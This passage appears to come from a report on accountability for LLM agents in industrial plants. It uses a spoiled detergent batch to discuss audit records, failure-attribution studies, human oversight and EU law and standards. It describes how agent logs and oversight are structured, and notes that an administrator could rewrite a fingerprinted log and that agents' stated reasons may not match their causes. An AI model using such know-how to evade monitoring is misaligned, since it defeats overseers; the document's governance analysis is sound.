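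The download had failed three times in the previous month. Nothing went wrong on those days because the steam supply had not changed. The operations manager received a weekly report that listed all three failures.

### What the record must hold

To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need at least the following:

| Part of the record | Entry for the spoiled batch | What an investigator can check |
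|---|---|---|
| Plant state | Tank 1 empty, steam on | What the agents could know about the plant |
| Data age | Steam forecast three hours old | Whether the agent used outdated data |
| Agent and model version | Planning agent 2.3, exact LLM version and prompt | Whether a recent update changed its behaviour |
| Active limits | 55–65 °C, maximum age for sensor readings only | Which rules applied at the time |
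| Messages between agents | Plan sent to the tank 1 agent at 09:02 | How the error spread |
| Alternatives | Start at 15:00, with a late delivery | Whether the agent had considered a safe option |
| Check result | Pass, with rule version and simulated temperatures | Whether a rule failed or was missing |
| Human approvals | None for this batch; the manager approved automatic planning in March | Who accepted the risk |
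| Final command | Heat tank 1 to 60 °C, sent at 10:00 | Whether the command matched the plan |

Many logs leave out agents' inputs and contain only what the agents produce. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to find the agent and the step responsible for each of 220 failed runs of three LLM agent systems. With the full record, it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, their configuration and the system's design, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. In the detergent plant, a log of outputs would contain a sensible-looking plan and a correct heating command, but not the old forecast.

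Alternatives to an LLM agent's decision are hard to record because the agent may have generated only one option. If someone asks it for alternatives afterwards, its answer is not evidence of what it considered when it made the decision.

The record should also include the measured result, such as the tank's temperature after the command. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may execute, distinguishes records of what happened from records of what was decided. Conventional plant logs mostly record what happened. The historian would show the tank cooling after 11:00 but would have no entry for the check that allowed the plan to proceed.

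### Identifiers, clocks and protection against alteration

Since these entries come from several programs, an investigator needs a way to connect them. The planning agent can give its plan an identifier, such as P-417, that every later message, check and command includes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one record per decision, containing the rule behind it and links to the original request, the calling agent's record and the record of any tool used. At the detergent plant, an investigator could follow the links from the heating command back to the plan, and from the plan to the 06:00 forecast.

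The links also have to reach a person. A command can carry valid credentials even if nobody can tell who authorised the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers this more dangerous than a command without credentials, because it looks legitimate. The paper cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. It infers that accountability may be missing in about three quarters of deployments. That inference is too strong, because an organisation that can trace actions in most of its environments, but not all, also falls outside the 28%. In the detergent plant, a timer starts the planning agent, so the record should name whoever set the timer and whoever approved automatic planning.

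Synchronised clocks matter when the order of events is in dispute. If the update had arrived at 08:59:40 and the planning agent's log showed it reading the forecast at 09:00:00, the agent would seem to have ignored the update. But if the agent's clock were 30 seconds fast, the agent would have read the forecast at 08:59:30, before the update arrived. If every clock is within one second of the true time, an investigator can be sure of the order only when two timestamps are more than two seconds apart. Links between records also help, because a reply must come after the message it answers, whatever the clocks show.

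People with something to hide may want to change the record. To expose such changes, the system can calculate a short digital fingerprint of each entry and include it in the next one, so that any later change breaks the chain. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) combines a tree of such fingerprints with a secret key for each agent to sign its actions, and claims that nobody can then alter the history. However, an administrator who controls the whole log and the keys could recalculate everything without detection, unless the company regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as its insurer. If an entry is wrong, the company should add a correction that refers to it and leave the original in place.

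None of this makes an entry true. If a faulty sensor reports 60 °C, the software will sign and preserve the wrong temperature.

A permanent record can also harm the people in it, for example by showing how quickly each operator answers alerts. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends redaction, limits on how long data are kept, or summaries in place of full content. A company could put only a code for each person in the permanent chain and store the names separately, where it can delete them.

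Some of the evidence may belong to another company. Lam and colleagues found that responsibilities often become unclear when twins cross organisational boundaries, and that poor audit mechanisms make tracing harder. Only the neighbouring factory's log can show whether that factory sent the update at 08:00. The detergent company should agree on access to such logs when it signs the steam contract, since the neighbour may be reluctant to hand them over after an expensive failure.

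### Replaying the inputs and reproducing the output

With a complete record, an investigator can restore the plant state, forecast and prompt from 09:00, see what information the planning agent had, and repeat the action check. Rerunning the language model, however, may produce a different plan.

Repeated runs can still help identify the probable cause of a decision. Suppose the investigator runs the planning agent 100 times with the old forecast, and it starts the batch at 10:00 in 70 of them. With the 08:00 update and everything else unchanged, it does so in only 2. The old forecast was then very probably the cause, even though no run shows exactly what happened on the day. Chen and colleagues let an agent rerun failed systems in a similar way to test its hypotheses about the cause. It found the right step in 33% of cases, compared with 30% from the record alone, a modest gain. The method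 also requires the same model version, which a supplier may have withdrawn by the time an investigation starts.

An agent's explanation needs a similar test. Suppose the planning agent wrote that it chose 10:00 "to avoid the afternoon rush on the bottling line". The investigator can remove the afternoon rush from the input and rerun the agent several times. If the agent still nearly always chooses 10:00, the rush was probably not the main reason. The explanation is not evidence of the cause, but it belongs in the record because another agent or a person may have relied on it.

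There is some evidence that models' answers leave out information they have processed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open-weight models to find the faulty step in records of failed agent runs, and trained a simple classifier to find it from the models' internal activations. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right in 48% of the shorter cases, while the model's answers were right in at most 14%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failures that doesn't appear in their answers, but part of the difference could also come from training, because the classifier had learned from labelled failures and the models had not. The study was about mistakes made by other agents, so it offers only indirect evidence about how well a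 model explains its own actions.

### How well software finds the fault

Reading long records takes time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, needed three experts and about 84 hours of work to label 184 failed runs. The best language-model method they tested found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

Models have improved since then. On parts of the same dataset, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra identified the step in 52% of short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39% of longer ones. The percentages for the longer runs imply that only 28 were tested, so small differences between models mean little.

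Longer records are harder to analyse. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. Its method searches the record for suspicious steps, then checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction. It found the exact step in 24% of cases and the responsible role in 51%. The role result is only 11 percentage points better than always naming the role most often responsible in each type of task, which would have been right 40% of the time.

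In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe software that learns from labelled failures to rank the steps in a record. They show how much the result depends on the kind of failure.

| Source of results | Failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 natural | 14% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140 natural, long | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 natural, full record | 30% |
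| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural | 27% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 with deliberately inserted errors | 91% |

The runs with inserted errors were also shorter, at about 6 records each compared with 27 steps in the natural failures, so guessing alone would be right more often on them. Still, a company that tests its diagnostic software by planting faults could easily overestimate how well the software will work after a real incident.

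Experts often disagree as well. When two annotators labelled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same role in 66% of cases and the same step in 40%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. Kim and colleagues argue that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that earlier tests marked sensible answers as wrong because they allowed only one. They may well be right, but then a software diagnosis can't settle a dispute in which people would reasonably disagree.

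Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and choose the earliest if there are several. Under this rule, the planning agent in the detergent plant is at fault for using the old forecast. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later checker was supposed to catch the error and could still have prevented the failure, they attribute the failure to the checker.

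It is debatable whether the action check was supposed to catch an old forecast, since nobody had given it a rule for that. But if a company extended this approach to people, the blame would probably fall on the operator, who was supervising the agents and had until 10:00 to cancel the batch. Both definitions are reasonable for repairing software, but they were not designed to decide whom to discipline.

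These studies all used tasks such as web research, programming and travel planning, not industrial processes. Finding faults might be easier in a plant because sensors provide independent measurements, or harder because people and machines also cause failures. For now, the software is useful for suggesting where an engineer should look first.

### Who could have prevented the failure

The people involved had different opportunities to influence the decision. In the table, the developer is whoever made the planning agent, and the integrator is the firm that connected the agent to the twin and wrote the action check.

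| | Foresee | Prevent | Notice | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, because downloads often fail | Yes, by making the agent reject old forecasts | No | No |
| Integrator | Yes, because it connected the forecast | Yes, with a maximum age for forecasts | Only during tests before handover | No |
| Operating company | Yes, with a proper risk assessment | Yes, by requiring a test with missing data | Yes, by auditing failed downloads | Only through its staff |
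| Operations manager | Yes, after three failures | Yes, by asking for a new rule or a clearer alert | Yes, in the weekly report | Yes, if aware of the update |
| Operator | Hardly, without knowing what source 7 was | No, without authority to change the rules | In principle, from one unclear alert | Yes, before heating began |

The operator was the only person in the plant who received the alert that day, but had the least chance to prevent the design fault. The manager and the integrator seem to carry most responsibility, because the manager had a month of warnings and the integrator had already seen the need for a maximum age for sensor readings. The developer shares some responsibility, unless the manual clearly warned that the agent does not check the age of its data.

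The operating company has to answer for the whole arrangement, whatever its share of the legal liability, because it chose the suppliers, the staffing and the degree of autonomy. It shouldn't be able to avoid that responsibility by blaming the integrator, and the integrator shouldn't be able to avoid its own by blaming the developer.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that such a division always works. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people can fairly be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens. With an ordinary machine, users can learn from the manual what to expect. Whoever puts the machine into use accepts responsibility as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

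Machines that learn during operation disrupt this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed since delivery, and neither could the building's owner. Such a system has to try things out to learn, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

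The spoiled batch is not a good example of such a gap, because the planning agent did not learn during operation and people could have foreseen both causes, an old forecast and a missing rule. The case would be closer to Matthias's if the agent had learned over several months that updates rarely matter and had stopped downloading them. Nobody would have written that rule, and an engineer might not have been able to find it in the model.

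The most common reply is that no responsibility gap exists even then, because an organisation chose to use a machine it could not fully predict. Matthias answers that people can't do without such systems, since simpler machines can't handle tasks like exploring planets or managing traffic. His argument is unconvincing for the detergent plant, which could go back to a schedule made by a person. The company therefore had a real choice and should answer for it.

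However, being responsible for taking a risk is different from being to blame for every result. Suppose the company had tested the agent for a year, limited what it could do and monitored its downloads, but the agent still failed in a way nobody had imagined. The company should explain what happened, pay for the damage and prevent a repetition, but it would be harsh to blame anyone. Matthias himself accepts that society sometimes bears the cost of an accident without blaming anybody, for example through insurance. Whether this leaves a "gap" depends largely on whether responsibility means only blame or also includes these duties.

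Another reply is that people can control what a machine does without predicting what it will propose. They can read the rules of an action check even if, as Matthias worries, nobody can read the system's knowledge. If the check had rejected forecasts more than an hour old, it would have stopped the plan regardless of what the agent had learned. Such checks narrow the responsibility gap considerably, except where a rule is missing.

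### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent such gaps through design. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The detergent plant failed this condition. The steam was about to stop and the company did not want to waste a batch, but the agents carried on because they had received neither the update nor a warning about the missing data.

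The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome back to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". That person must also understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects. A record can identify the person but cannot ensure that they have this understanding. In the detergent plant, the record identifies the manager who approved automatic planning in March. If the manager did not know that the plans depended on a forecast from next door, the condition is not met, even though the signature is genuine. Before anyone signs such an approval, the company could ask them to explain what the agent will do if its data stop arriving.

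Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A plant in which agents work within preset limits could satisfy both, which makes the approach more practical for industry than requiring constant prior approval. But it is difficult to measure how well a system responds to reasons, and people in a plant may have different reasons. If the agents follow the company's wish for more output while the operator wants a slower pace, management may have meaningful control while the operator has very little.

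### The moral crumple zone

A company may also be tempted to satisfy the tracing condition by naming the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this person can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

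After the spoiled batch, the first internal report might read "operator failed to respond to alert". That would be true, but it would leave out the 13 other messages, the unclear wording, the missing rule and the manager's weekly reports. The company might then retrain the operator and change nothing else, so the next failed download could spoil another batch.

Detailed records can lead investigators to find more mistakes by operators than by managers. Software typically stores every click and missed alert in the control room, while decisions about staffing or alert settings may survive only in old e-mails, if at all. To correct for this, the company should record design decisions in the same system, including who set each alert's priority, who decided how many agents one operator supervises, and who turned down a proposed rule.

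Operators are sometimes at fault. If the operator had read the alert, understood that the steam forecast was out of date and ignored the problem, some blame would be fair. Operators may also want real responsibility, because it comes with authority and respect. Elish's argument does not excuse every mistake, but it is a good reason to check whether the person had understandable information, enough time, the authority to act and an action that would have worked. Here the operator had the authority and almost two hours, and could have cancelled the batch, but somebody else had written the alert without explaining what had failed and why it mattered.

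## What law and standards require of those in charge

Spoiling the batch would probably break no law on AI. It cost the detergent company money but endangered nobody, and in a factory the EU's strictest rules apply mainly to AI whose failure could hurt people. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The operating company is normally the deployer, but it is also the provider if it builds its own agent. The Act calls these companies "operators", but it places no duties on the person on shift.

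### When an agent counts as high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act contains a product rule with two conditions. The agent must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. The list includes laws on machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

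Annex III also classes as high-risk the safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals give the example of a system that monitors water pressure. The detergent plant operates none of these services, so its agents can be high-risk only if they fall under the product rule, assign work based on personal traits or monitor workers' performance.

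The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

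An agent that only plans batches is therefore outside the definition in most plants. The tank 1 agent is harder to classify. It is meant to protect a bearing and keep production going, but it can request a higher temperature, and overheated liquid could scald someone. The plant's separate safety controller would normally shut off the steam first. The Omnibus does not specify whether to judge the agent's failure with or without that protection.

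A supplier would argue that the agent endangers nobody while the safety controller works, and an inspector could reply that safety controllers sometimes fail. The supplier's reading seems more practical, because under the inspector's, almost any agent that can change a set point would qualify and the exclusion for optimisation would mean little. But the supplier's reading is convincing only if the safety controller is independent of the agent.

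### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
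| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for products under Annex I, and the latest date for new AI requirements for machinery |

Older systems can remain exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules for much longer. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a product before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the rules until the design changes significantly. This test is workable for a device that stays the same for ten years, but suppliers of LLM agents may replace the language model several times a year. The Omnibus does not specify which of these replacements would be significant.

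### Logs, oversight and competent people

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. For industrial systems, the article does not list the entries a log must contain. A supplier could therefore claim that a log complies even if it leaves out an agent's inputs.

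Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
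- stop the system in a safe state

None of these requirements calls for people to approve the agents' actions in advance. Supervision can satisfy Article 14, and so can preset limits if somebody is able to monitor the agents and step in. An agent that decides for itself whether to inform people, which is level 9 on the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, would be hard to reconcile with the article. Because the system must stop in a safe state, a button that only freezes the software may not be enough. In a tank with a reacting batch, for example, the feed has to stop before the stirrer.

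The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

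The word "authority" matters most here. If the detergent company had a high-risk agent and named the operator as its overseer, but required a call to the operations manager before anyone stopped the agent, the operator would have the training but arguably not the authority. "Support" could similarly apply to staffing, because an operator who supervises twelve agents during an alarm flood has little chance to oversee any of them. However, the article sets no maximum number of agents and leaves the company free to organise its own staff, so an inspector would have to judge each case.

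Article 26 also requires the company to ensure that input data are relevant, as far as it controls them. If the planning agent had been high-risk, the company could have held its neighbour responsible for the steam forecast, but would itself have been responsible for the failed download.

### The exception for machinery

These duties do not apply directly to much of the equipment in a factory. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not apply to high-risk AI in products under Section B, which is subject only to the classification rule and a few provisions on testing and on other laws.

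The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on logs and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, log-keeping by providers, monitoring after sale and incident reports. A manufacturer will therefore have to design a machine that people can oversee. But the list of provisions omits Article 26, so it does not require the operating company to appoint someone with the authority to oversee the machine.

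One AI system might stop a bottling line when a person reaches into it, while another relieves excess pressure in a steam vessel. Both protect workers, but if both are high-risk, only the deployer of the pressure system must follow Article 26, starting in August 2028, because pressure equipment is still in Section A. The Commission may limit some of the AI Act's duties for Section A products where other laws protect people equally well, but it cannot limit the duties in Article 26.

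The main argument for the exception is that manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. This is a real burden in a sector where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on machinery* (2023). But a burden on manufacturers hardly explains why the duties of deployers should disappear.

Other laws fill part of the gap. Under the EU directive on work equipment, employers must provide suitable equipment, maintain it, and inform and train the workers who use it. A company that put an untrained person in charge of a learning machine would probably break the directive's rules. But these rules are less specific than Article 26 and do not mention the authority to override an AI system.

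### Machines that learn and machines that move

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It covers both physical safety devices and software sold separately to perform a safety function. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", a category listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. This requirement also meets the second condition of the AI Act's product rule.

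The Regulation gives no definition that settles which systems are self-evolving. A camera system that keeps learning in the plant clearly qualifies, but a supplier might argue that a model trained at the factory and then frozen does not, because its behaviour no longer evolves. If that is right, the frozen model could avoid both the compulsory outside assessment and the high-risk category, even though it might be just as hard to understand.

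The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover software updates and changes in behaviour that the manufacturer already foresees when selling the machine. Annex III of the Regulation adds detailed requirements for control systems that evolve and act with some autonomy:

- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, which have to be available for one year.
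- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

For machines in general, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. If the detergent company let a learning agent control the stirrer, the agent would be allowed to try different speeds, but not one that might break the shaft. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it will do and why. This requirement comes closer than Article 14 to requiring the reasons that were missing from DLR's records at Jülich.

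Under the new Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, must have a supervisory function where relevant. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery manufacturers, explains that the machine sends information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Annex III limits the supervisor to these actions and permits them only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is inactive.

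The bulldozer collision at Wilpinjong illustrates this rule, although EU law did not apply there. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, so a screen that omitted a nearby excavator would probably not comply. But the trainee was also busy with another dozer, and the Regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

A plant can also take on a manufacturer's duties by changing a machine. This happens if the manufacturer did not foresee the change, whether physical or digital, and the change creates or increases a risk that requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. If the detergent company let an agent run the bottling line faster than its guards were designed for, the company could no longer treat the line's safety as the manufacturer's responsibility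 alone.

### Compensation when someone is hurt

The rules described so far aim to prevent accidents. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers compensation afterwards. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over a network. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

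Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. The detergent company could not use it to recover the cost of its spoiled batch and would have to rely on its contracts. A technician whose hand was crushed because an agent failed to stop the bottling line could claim from the agent's manufacturer without proving negligence.

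The technician still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, which is difficult with an AI system whose workings only the supplier knows. Under the directive, once the technician has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

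A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technician shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, still faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

Logs could decide such a case, but companies may delete them before it begins.

| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
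| Machinery Regulation, safety decisions of self-evolving systems | One year |
| Machinery Regulation, interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after each upload |
| Product Liability Directive, time to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable | Three years |
| Product Liability Directive, usual final limit after the product goes on sale | Ten years |

The operating company may hold the most useful logs but not be a party to the lawsuit. The directive's disclosure rule covers only the claimant and the defendant, so national law determines whether a court can demand records from anyone else. It would be sensible to keep all logs related to an injury until the time for claims has passed, even if the minimum retention period is shorter.

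The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An agent installed in 2025 therefore remains under the old rules, which do not clearly cover software. A later update or the agent's own learning could bring it under the new rules if the product changes substantially as a result.

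A directive also needs national legislation, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for that as well. The injured technician would sue under the law of a member state, and details such as court procedure will differ between countries. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot apply the directive directly against a private company.

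### Guidance from CISA and its partners

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more specific advice for operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. CISA, which protects critical infrastructure in the United States, led the nine security agencies from seven countries that published it. The advice is for the companies that own and operate such infrastructure. Its disclaimer makes all action under it voluntary, but a regulator, insurer or customer could still refer to it when judging whether a company had been careful.

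The advice from CISA and its partners is stricter than EU law in places. They write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. They also want companies to log an AI system's inputs as well as its outputs, under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

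The agencies prefer systems in which the plant sends data out to the AI but the AI has no permanent path back into the plant. This fits a digital shadow much better than a digital twin. Xia's agents, for example, need that return path, which an intruder could also use. A company could follow the advice by letting agents make recommendations outside the control network and having a person enter the changes, but it would lose the speed that makes agents attractive.

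Several recommendations address the operator's workload. One is to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an agent checks the stirrer 1,000 times and there is one real fault. If the agent detects the fault but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, the operator receives about ten false alarms and one real one. The operator could reasonably stop believing the agent, even though the supplier could call it 99% accurate.

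CISA and its partners also recommend training people to check AI output against other sensors, setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and planning how to bypass a failed AI system. They acknowledge that tools for explaining AI decisions may be inadequate for operational technology, and that most international AI standards suit office IT better than industrial equipment.

### Two technical standards

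Two documents from the standards bodies ISO and IEC come closer to the needs of a plant. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on AI and functional safety, distinguishes the ways in which AI can affect a safety function. Simplified, its levels would apply to the detergent plant as follows:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety function | An agent that decides when to stop the bottling line |
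| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A model that drafts the safety controller's program |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The tank 1 agent, whose mistakes could make the safety controller act more often |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | An agent that orders empty bottles |

Level C is especially useful for the unclear case under the Omnibus. An agent outside the safety function can still have a measurable effect on safety. If a safety controller fails once in 100 demands, an agent that raises the number of demands from one in ten years to one a year makes an accident ten times as likely, from about once in 1,000 years to once in 100.

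TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can assess them with existing safety standards, need additional methods, or have no adequate methods yet. An LLM agent working inside a safety function would probably be in the last group. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include them.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) deals with controllability, the ability to intervene in how an AI system works. It covers what a controller must be able to observe, how the system moves between states, and how control passes from one party to another, including the cost of the transfer and what happens under uncertainty. It also describes ways to test these functions, which an engineer could use to check whether the tank 1 agent releases the steam valve when the operator takes over.

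Under TS 8200, the controller can be an authorised person or another external agent. This makes sense technically, because software may have to act faster than a person can. But it also means a supplier could describe an agent as controllable when only another agent can stop it in time, so a company that wants human oversight has to ask whether the controller is a person.

Neither document is compulsory, but a contract can make either one binding between the parties. Following them does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with the AI Act. That presumption requires harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

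### A scheduling agent and a safety agent

Suppose the detergent company buys two new systems, a scheduler and a guard agent, in 2029, after all the dates have passed. The scheduler assigns batches to tanks and chooses their start times. It does not assign people to jobs, and the plant stays safe even if its plans are bad. The guard agent uses cameras to recognise a person reaching into the bottling line and stops the machine. It keeps learning from new images.

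The scheduler is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act does not require its supplier to provide logs or a stop button, although the company can require them in the contract. The guard agent is a self-evolving safety component, so an outside body has to assess it. It is high-risk under the AI Act, but its detailed requirements come from the Machinery Regulation because it is part of a machine.

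| | Scheduler | Guard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Must pay compensation if a defect injures someone | The same, plus outside assessment, risk assessment, records and design for oversight |
| Integrator | Mainly duties under its contract | Possibly a manufacturer's duties, if it combines machines or changes them substantially |
| Operating company | Measures to support staff's AI literacy, and general workplace safety | General workplace safety, including training, but not Article 26 directly |
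| Operator on shift | The usual duty to work safely and follow training | The same |

The AI Act requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though it no longer obliges them to ensure a sufficient level. This duty applies to the scheduler. Oddly, the exception for machinery, read literally, removes it for the guard agent, where ignorance would be more dangerous. Ordinary safety training should cover much of the same material, but a company that simply follows the AI Act's categories could train its staff on the scheduler and not on the guard agent.

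If the guard agent protected a gas network instead, Annex III could make it high-risk, and a company using it would then have to follow Article 26. If the scheduler began choosing technicians by how fast they had worked, it would also become high-risk because of its effect on workers.

### Agents from several suppliers

The rules work best when one supplier sells one system for a stated purpose. Suppose an integrator connects the scheduler to the guard agent so that the line can run faster when no maintenance is planned. The scheduler misses a late repair, the guard agent allows full speed, and the line injures a technician before it can stop. The supplier sold the scheduler as a planning tool, but connecting it to the guard agent meant that its failure could injure someone, even though its code had not changed.

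EU machinery law partly covers systems of connected machines. It requires manufacturers to assess interactions between components, and with other machines in a coordinated assembly. The integrator would probably be responsible for the combined system if it supplied the whole line, or if connecting the machines was a substantial modification. Machines designed to work together must also have stop controls that can stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous.

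These rules are written as if somebody designs the combination, but nobody does when agents find one another through a directory like DLR's. Perhaps no integrator knew that the guard agent would use the scheduler's data. The operating company allowed such connections, so it is the best candidate for assessing them, but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation clearly gives it that task.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of the parts it uses, including the supplier of a general-purpose language model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. This rule helps when one company builds on another's product, but it does not clearly cover two finished agents that merely exchange messages. It is also not on the list of AI Act rules that the Commission must transfer to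 machinery.

Oversight has the same weakness, because the operator may be unable to follow or abort a task that several agents share, even if each supplier provides a good log and a safe stop for its own agent. The logs may use different identifiers and clocks. For pressure equipment or a gas network, Article 26 would require the company to appoint a competent overseer, but that person could not fix these problems alone.

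The injured technician is in a somewhat better position. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the technician can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. When judging whether a product is defective, a court can also consider the foreseeable effects of products connected to it. But the claim still requires at least one defective product. Two agents can each work as specified and still cause harm together, as when the two heaters passed separate checks and then overloaded a cable. A court might decide that one supplier should have foreseen the combination, or that neither agent was defective.

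Until the law is clearer, the operating company can settle much of this when it buys the agents. Its contracts could name one party to assess every new connection, and could require shared identifiers in the logs and a tested way to stop joint tasks. The company could also prevent agents from using a new data source until that party approves it. This would make the system somewhat less flexible but ensure that somebody knows which agents depend on one another.
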